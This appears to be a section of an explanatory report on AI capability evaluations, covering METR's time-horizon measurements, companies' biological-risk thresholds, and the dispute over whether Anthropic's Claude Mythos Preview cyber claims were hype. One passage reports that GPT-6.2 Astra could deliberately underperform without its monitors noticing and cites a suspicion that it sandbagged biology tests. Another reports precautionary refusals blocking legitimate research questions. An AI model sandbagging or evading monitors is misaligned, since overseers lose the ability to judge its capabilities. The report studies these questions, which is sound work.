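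METR now also uses other measures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. METR first applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from a program that volunteers had already improved 78 times, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. This method doesn't reduce every result to a pass or a fail, and it includes the cost of running experiments. However, it covers only one task so far, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

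Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, including a cheaper version of the same contest. METR said the tests were not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's own pace of research.

### Whose hours METR counts

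Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of people METR timed on HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's original set. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional networks. They completed the 97 tasks 286 times in total, or about three times per task, and some people did several tasks. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few acquaintances to "humans".

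Witkin also objects to METR's hourly pay of $50 to $100, which meant people earned more by taking longer. METR offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, but only one person per task could win the speed bonus, and he thinks most people still gained by working slowly.

His best evidence is METR's own comparison of its contractors with its staff. On issues from METR's codebase, the staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If the same ratio applied to every task, Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would become between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for someone who knew the project.

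METR acknowledges that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and recommends interpreting a two-hour task as a task that takes a newcomer two hours. This seems a reasonable choice for a measurement, because the model is also new to the project. But the maintainers' times are the relevant ones for an employer thinking of replacing an established worker.

Other errors make the human times too short rather than too long. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who struggled for hours and gave up. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%, though this is much too small to cancel the maintainers' advantage.

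Defenders of the chart often reply that the trend matters more than the exact hours. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would be unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. An expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but might save most of the time on a ten-hour one, so better baselines could shorten the long tasks more than the short ones and make growth look slower. ErnestScribbler's analysis gives some reassurance about random errors in the human times. But it could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, and it doesn't show what would happen if experts in each task replaced the contractors.

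Witkin's other main worry is contamination. He estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original set had public solutions, which models might have seen in training, and that almost two thirds carried some risk of contamination. METR tested for this in the newer set by removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of it. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, in either direction. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose result is one of the most widely quoted. Its horizon fell by 40%, mainly because it had done extremely well on four public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Contamination therefore does not seem to explain the overall trend.

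### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. As Witkin notes, METR lists the main differences: a computer can score the answer, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely short, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and nothing changes unless the model changes it. METR gave each task a "messiness" score based on 16 such features. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

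Those models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the 30% is weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction still matters. METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. It replies that horizons in other fields have grown at similar exponential rates, although from very different starting points.

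The clearest example of the difference comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in public software projects and automated tests check the fixes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a March 2026 study of fixes that passed these tests but that the projects' maintainers would not accept. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that passed, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

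A rejection rate like that would change a time horizon drastically. Suppose maintainers would reject half of Opus 4.6's passing solutions, whatever the length of the task. Only a quarter of its attempts would be fit to merge on 12-hour tasks, where it passes half the time, and 40% on tasks of 1 hour and 10 minutes, where it passes 80% of the time. Its success rate would not reach 50% at any length, so it would have no 50% horizon under this stricter definition.

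This calculation is too harsh to take literally. Maintainers also send back plenty of work by people, and a model can often fix a clumsy change once someone has pointed out what is wrong. The rejection rate may also differ between SWE-bench and METR's tasks, and between older and newer models. But the calculation shows that "completed the task" can mean two very different things. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* raises a useful practical question, which is whether the job comes with a reliable automatic check. If it does, the reviewer expects models to manage month-long tasks half the time within five years, but much software work has no such check.

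METR has also tried to measure how much time models save. In a randomised trial, models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, even though the best time horizons were already about an hour. A follow-up suggests that newer models speed developers up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the follow-up probably understated the gain. Others now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

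Naam compares METR's chart with work inside AI companies. He calculates that models at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and concludes that METR-style estimates exceed the real figure at Google by a factor of 41. But that factor relies on an extrapolation from a general index of model ability. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart is about four hours, which is 27 times the Google figure. OpenAI's own figures also fall well short of the chart. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October.

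Much of that gap may come from whose working time each side measures. METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. If people who knew the code were faster by the same factor, a task rated at four hours on METR's scale would take them 13 to 48 minutes. That is still longer than nine minutes, but the remaining difference is small enough that messier tasks or a different model could account for it.

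## Biological-risk thresholds and the phrase "cannot rule out"

Biological-risk thresholds mostly concern uplift, meaning how much a model would help a person with little training make a biological weapon, whereas METR's time horizons measure what a model can do alone. Nobody can safely test uplift of this kind directly, so developers use harmless tasks as stand-ins. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stricter safeguards to models that might have crossed such a threshold, although neither company had determined that its models had done so.

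### How the safeguards came into force

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first use of that level. The new measures included classifiers (separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous answers) and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but it "could not rule out the need" for them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

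Anthropic had less choice in this decision than it seemed. As the company describes its policy, a model needs the higher level if it reaches the threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that it is sufficiently far below, so an inconclusive test has the same consequence as a positive one. Anthropic had already decided to use the stricter safeguards for its next top model, partly to gain practice with them, and said it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It also released later models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 under ASL-3.

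In June 2025, o3, one of OpenAI's most advanced models, was below the company's "High" threshold for biology, according to BGR. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software, and treated it as High. In its report on the model's safety tests, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp", and it reasoned that a series of improvements could take a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 and was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in 2026.

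The wording has since become firmer. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes in one place that Astra "reaches" the High level and concludes in another that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". In November OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes that decision and notes that results on OpenAI's High-level biology tests had slightly worsened, although an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

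The companies' thresholds are similar but not identical. Anthropic's covers models that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's covers models that could give "meaningful assistance" to beginners with some relevant training, enabling them to make a biological or chemical threat. The first level in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers models that help people who have low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Later that year, the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level.

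A model that helped people obtain a weapon but not make one would meet Anthropic's definition but might not meet OpenAI's. Google's definition refers to expected harm, so it may also depend on how many people are likely to try. None of the three definitions quantifies how much help is enough. Stelling and colleagues, who criticised this kind of wording, assessed twelve frameworks and gave Anthropic's the highest overall score, 34%.

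### What written tests can rule out

Written tests used to give fairly clear evidence that a model was below the threshold, because a model that knew less than experts about practical laboratory problems was unlikely to be much use to a novice. Luca Righetti, who helped run the largest laboratory trial of uplift, argues in an essay for METR (2026) that this reasoning stopped working in 2025, when models began to outperform experts. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold either, because answering questions about an experiment is different from getting a beginner through one.

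OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four sets of questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The thresholds are based on how well scientists did, and the last column counts every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
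| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With the adjustment, Astra is above the threshold on three of the four. OpenAI may retire two of those three, because scores on them are probably close to their ceiling.

The tacit-knowledge result depends heavily on scoring choices. OpenAI says it sets the other three thresholds at the 80th percentile of experts, but for this test it sets the threshold at 80%, the share of questions on which the experts' most common answer is right. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the 80th percentile of experts on this test was 63%. Astra would have narrowly passed a 63% threshold without any adjustment.

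Refusals matter even more. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a later model for approved laboratories. It has the same weights as Astra and no extra training, so comparing the two gives an unusually clean measure of the effect of refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the tacit-knowledge questions and scored 78.3% before any adjustment. Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, so its score understated its knowledge by about 15 percentage points.

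Counting refusals as correct answers, by contrast, overstates a model's ability. GPT-Rosalind-6's adjusted score was 85%, five points lower than Astra's, although both have the same underlying model. A version that never refused would presumably score between 78.3% and 85%. On a 60-question test, that is 47 to 51 correct answers, and the 80% threshold is 48.

A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that when researchers told GPT-6.2 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. thezvi suspects that the model did something similar in its biology tests without being told to.

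These problems are more serious for OpenAI's next threshold, "Critical", which covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without human help. OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction and design. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need Critical safeguards. But OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says the thresholds for three of the tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. It reduced one source of error by testing a version of Astra trained not to refuse. The low scores are reasonable evidence that Astra is not at the Critical level, but they don't establish this as firmly as a high score on a realistic task would establish the opposite.

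### Trials with people at a computer

Uplift trials are more realistic than written tests of the model alone, because they measure what people achieve with the model's help. In January 2024 OpenAI gave written planning tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and the internet and some with only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

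Later models have done better. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to its ASL-3 decision, but that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

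Companies also consult specialists. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent trained not to refuse. They saw substantial potential uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold is about novices, who may be the least able to notice those mistakes.

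Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, ran a larger study of novices. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds did longer programming tasks, each with or without AI. Participants could use several leading models and spend up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

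The effect is large, and the lower end of the interval is a 2.6-fold improvement. The comparison with experts is less reliable because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few participants also noticed that some questions from two public benchmarks were available online.

As in the British medical trial, novices using a model often did worse than the model alone, although here they still did much better with it than without it. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

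### Novices in a laboratory

All of those tasks took place on a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to a real laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

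Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus. They received safety training and a general introduction to language models, but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The models ran with their safety classifiers switched off. They included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, which Anthropic and OpenAI respectively had placed under precautionary safeguards.

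The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This null result (no statistically significant difference) does not show that the models made no difference. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the interval allows for a true success rate with AI anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

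In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results beforehand. The forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The ratio of those rates, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval, so the result doesn't refute it. But the 27% forecast was clearly wrong, because 4 of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 13%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that few novices could finish these tasks with mid-2025 models in eight weeks, but weak evidence about how much the models helped.

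The other results suggest a modest benefit. On cell culture, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

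If a company defined "significant" assistance as a tenfold increase in success on such a task, this trial would be good evidence that the models fell short for users like these, but it would not settle the matter if the company defined it as a doubling. Neither Anthropic's threshold nor OpenAI's specifies a multiple. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gave figures for the company's own trial of weapons acquisition, treating an uplift of about five times or more as a significant additional risk and about 2.8 times or less as a minimal one. If those figures applied to laboratory work, this trial's upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task would fall just inside the minimal range, but Anthropic set them for a different kind of task.

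The trial could also have understated the danger. Participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models may be better, and a determined person could take longer than eight weeks. But the trial could instead have overstated the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. The trial did not test whether AI helps trained scientists, and Righetti expects trials with trained scientists to be much harder to run.

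### Acting before there is proof

Righetti's main argument for early safeguards is that trials take too long. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waited for a trial to find danger before starting on them would have a dangerous model in use without safeguards ready.

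The other argument is that failing to protect a model that has crossed the threshold is much worse than protecting one that hasn't. Suppose it is 99 times as bad. Protection is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1%, since 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. Above that level, a company should protect the model even if it believes the model has probably not crossed the threshold. Boaz Barak of OpenAI took a similar view in a public post quoted by Fortune (2025), writing that releasing ChatGPT agent without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence.

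Classifiers used as a precaution sometimes block legitimate questions, and Astra refuses often enough that OpenAI now offers a separate model to biologists whose organisations pass its checks. This disruption is probably minor compared with a biological attack, but it affects people doing useful research and continues for as long as the company leaves open whether the model has crossed the threshold.

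Another objection is that the public may mistake a precaution for a finding of greater risk. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) announced an increase in risk, but the article's first sentence said only that the model "might" raise it. OpenAI had described an incremental improvement and a decision to be careful. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* finds that the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High a month before. So the label changed much more than the test results, although SecureBio found the new model better at tasks that required searching many sources.

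Journalists are responsible for their headlines, but the companies' wording makes the mistake easy. A company can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold whether the chance is 2% or 90%, and neither company has published its estimate. The phrase can also come shortly before a firm finding, as when OpenAI used it about cybersecurity in August 2026 and declared within weeks that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Some critics suspect that such warnings are advertising, a charge Anthropic faced over Claude Mythos Preview.

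Companies could reduce the confusion by publishing a rough probability alongside the label and saying what result would lead them to remove it. Anthropic partly did this in 2025. It said it might lift ASL-3 from Opus 4, and its figures for the acquisition trial give some idea of what result would be reassuring, but it published no probability.

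## Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale, because it considered the model too good at breaking into software. Critics replied that calling a product too powerful to sell is an effective way to advertise it. Outsiders have more evidence for judging this claim than they have for claims about biological risk, because the people who maintain a program can check whether a flaw in it is real.

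### What Anthropic claimed and published

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". According to the announcement, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The claim covers two skills, finding a mistake that an attacker could use and writing an exploit that uses it, for instance to crash or take control of a machine.

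*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests. The team put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and then many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file. The model could run the program to test its suspicions, and a final copy checked each report. The team concentrated on previously unreported flaws, so the model could not have remembered them from its training data.

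One of these was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic found it in about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, and think it would be hard to exploit.

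Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. In a separate test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published hashes of several unreleased reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April.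 A matching hash doesn't prove that the report is correct or that the model found the flaw without help.

The number of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Sampling error alone gives that figure a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 93%. But Anthropic chose the reports that looked most severe for human review, so the 198 were not a random sample, and the rate for the other reports could be different.

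The comparison with "all but the most skilled humans" has weaker support. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview with earlier models and notes that past reviewers missed particular flaws, but its evidence includes no human baseline for searching the same code.

Anthropic let about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software use Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common. It had no plans to release the model to everyone, but hoped to release models of that strength once it had safeguards to block dangerous uses. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction, and that they were most concerned about its ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

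### The critics

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, dismissed the affair within two days. NewsX (2026) reproduces his post on X: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." Accusing people of self-delusion is different from accusing them of marketing, since people who have deluded themselves believe what they are saying.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, felt that "we were played", to a certain degree. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that the test was easier than a real attack because "sandboxing" was off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Sandboxing confines a program so that an attacker who takes control of it cannot reach the rest of the computer. The first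 objection applies to the Firefox experiment, which tested the browser's script engine on its own, but not to all the evidence. Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit that combined four flaws and escaped a browser's sandboxes.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made a political version of the charge six months earlier. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing the company of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit oneself. On this theory, Anthropic wants to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. NewsX reports that Sacks also saw the Mythos announcement as part of a pattern of strong claims by AI firms.

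David Gerard, a writer critical of the technology industry, considers the model an advanced code reviewer whose reports people still have to sift for the real and serious flaws, according to Realtid's *Anthropics modell för kraftfull för att släppas*. Anthropic's procedure supports his point about review, since the company paid contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers. This review makes the model more expensive for defenders to use. Attackers have less need for it, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

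### What Aisle's small models had to do

The most influential technical objection came from Aisle, a security firm with its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, Aisle's founder and chief scientist, reports that all eight small, cheap models Aisle tested detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured most prominently. He concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists Marcus and the security expert Bruce Schneier among those who cited Aisle's objection.

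Aisle had given the small models a much easier task than Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. For the FreeBSD test, it showed them only the function that contained the flaw, told them that the function handled network data, pointed out which value came from outside, and asked for a security assessment. For the OpenBSD flaw, some prompts also hinted at the kind of mistake to look for, such as numbers that wrap around when they become too large. Even with this help, only one small model found the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another called the code robust.

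Detecting the flaw is also weak evidence unless the model can recognise safe code, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would get a perfect score. After a reader raised this point, Aisle ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Even a 10% rate would be a serious problem across FreeBSD's whole kernel (the core of the operating system), which has about 35,000 files, because reviewers would have 3,500 false alarms to dismiss.

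Fort acknowledges that the first test did not involve searching a whole codebase, but replies that a good harness narrows the search before the model looks closely, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. Aisle then ran a fairer test. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that has a small model write a briefing on each file, look for flaws in it, and review its own findings in several rounds. The three tasks compare as follows:

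| | Mythos Preview | Aisle's first test | Aisle's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code supplied | Whole project, with a starting file | One function containing the flaw | Every file, one at a time |
| Help | A request to find a vulnerability | Background and some hints | Model-written briefing; prompts tuned to common flaws |
| Tools | Could run and debug the program | None | Text search |
| Required result | Report with a working demonstration | Written assessment | Written report |

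With the scanner, the six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the full 1,653-line file, and did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18. Aisle also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with one of the cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Aisle examined the 30 to 40 most promising using coding assistants, and some were real, including one confirmed by FreeBSD's maintainer for that code. The model usage for all of this cost under $100.

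This is good evidence that cheap models can find some serious flaws without anyone pointing them to the right function. Aisle's earlier record supports the same conclusion. Before April, it had used a range of models to find more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. But neither test required an exploit. When Aisle asked the small models how they would overcome the main obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none found Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested plausible alternatives, but Aisle did not test whether they worked. Fort himself thinks the ability to write exploits is what distinguishes models like Mythos Preview. He considers exploits less relevant to defenders, which is reasonable, but Anthropic had restricted the model largely because of what attackers could do with them.

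### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests that Anthropic did not design. On expert-level challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. (METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more.) Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

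The institute's networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In this first round, the model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site called "Cooling Tower".

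Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had argued that the two models were equal, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. The stronger version that partners received in April completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

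The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. However, Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search.

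Organizations that used the model reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks, but it was using OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in the code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

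The curl result comes closest to a fair comparison because earlier tools had already searched the code. But curl is only one project, and a heavily audited one, so Mythos Preview may have had few flaws left to find. Together, the reports support Epoch AI's conclusion that the advance in exploits was large but the advance in finding flaws was uncertain. The model's skill at exploits may still have helped defenders, since attempting an exploit is a good way to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

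Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Zvi reports in *AI #166* that in April the White House was using the model widely and effectively vetoed Anthropic's plan to expand from about 50 companies to about 120, partly because it worried that the government might not get enough use of the model. This is some evidence that officials believed the model was useful, although the publicity they had heard may have influenced that belief.

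Also in June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that the world had not ended and that a model supposedly too dangerous to release was on sale two months later with "some guardrails". The absence of catastrophe proves little, because the restriction was meant to prevent harm. The release was in line with Anthropic's statement in April that it would release such models when it had safeguards, and the company was still limiting access to the full cyber abilities well after June. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) widened access in August, and in October the company introduced three access tiers, with weaker blocking for security professionals who qualify. Marcus would have a stronger case if the safeguards were easy to get around.

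### The precedent of GPT-2

Marcus sees this as a routine of "scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019. In February that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a much smaller version immediately, two intermediate ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was then OpenAI's research director, according to *Mythical monster* (2026). Marcus points out that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, also co-wrote the 2019 announcement.

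GPT-2 now looks harmless beside the models that followed it, so the episode is a fair reason to be wary of the same people's warnings. It is weaker evidence that the warnings were insincere. OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and promised to review it after six months, so releasing the model later was consistent with its plan. Nobody could have known in February 2019 how much misuse there would be, and the delay could have been sensible even if the danger never appeared.

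Anthropic also had a different kind of evidence for danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote plausible paragraphs, but its claim of harm depended on a forecast of what people would do with them. Anthropic could point to specific flaws in widely used software, some of which maintainers had confirmed and patched. Those flaws are direct evidence of what the model can do, though how many people would use such a model for attacks is still a forecast.

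### The marketing argument

The critics' general argument is that a developer's claim deserves little weight when the developer gains from seeming powerful, picks the test, and reports a result that outsiders cannot repeat.

Anthropic clearly gained attention. Low (2026), who considers the model "the real deal", still calls the announcement clever marketing, arguing that nothing makes people want a product more than withholding it. Marcus adds that Anthropic's valuation rose afterwards. The credits cost Anthropic less than their $100 million list price, and they introduced large companies to a model that it would later charge them for at five times the price of Opus 4.6. But withholding a product also loses sales. *Against credulous AI hype*, a sceptical post, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin as observing that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about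 three months. With demand growing that fast, a stronger model on general sale would probably have earned a great deal, so Anthropic's motives were probably mixed.

Anthropic did choose the tests behind the evidence it published at launch, and the choice made a large difference. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* calls "solid incremental progress". In the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two, which suggests a much larger improvement. The benchmark is probably less informative, because it is nearly saturated. By June, however, the case no longer depended on Anthropic's choice of tests, since the AI Security Institute had designed its own and the partners had tried the model on their own code.

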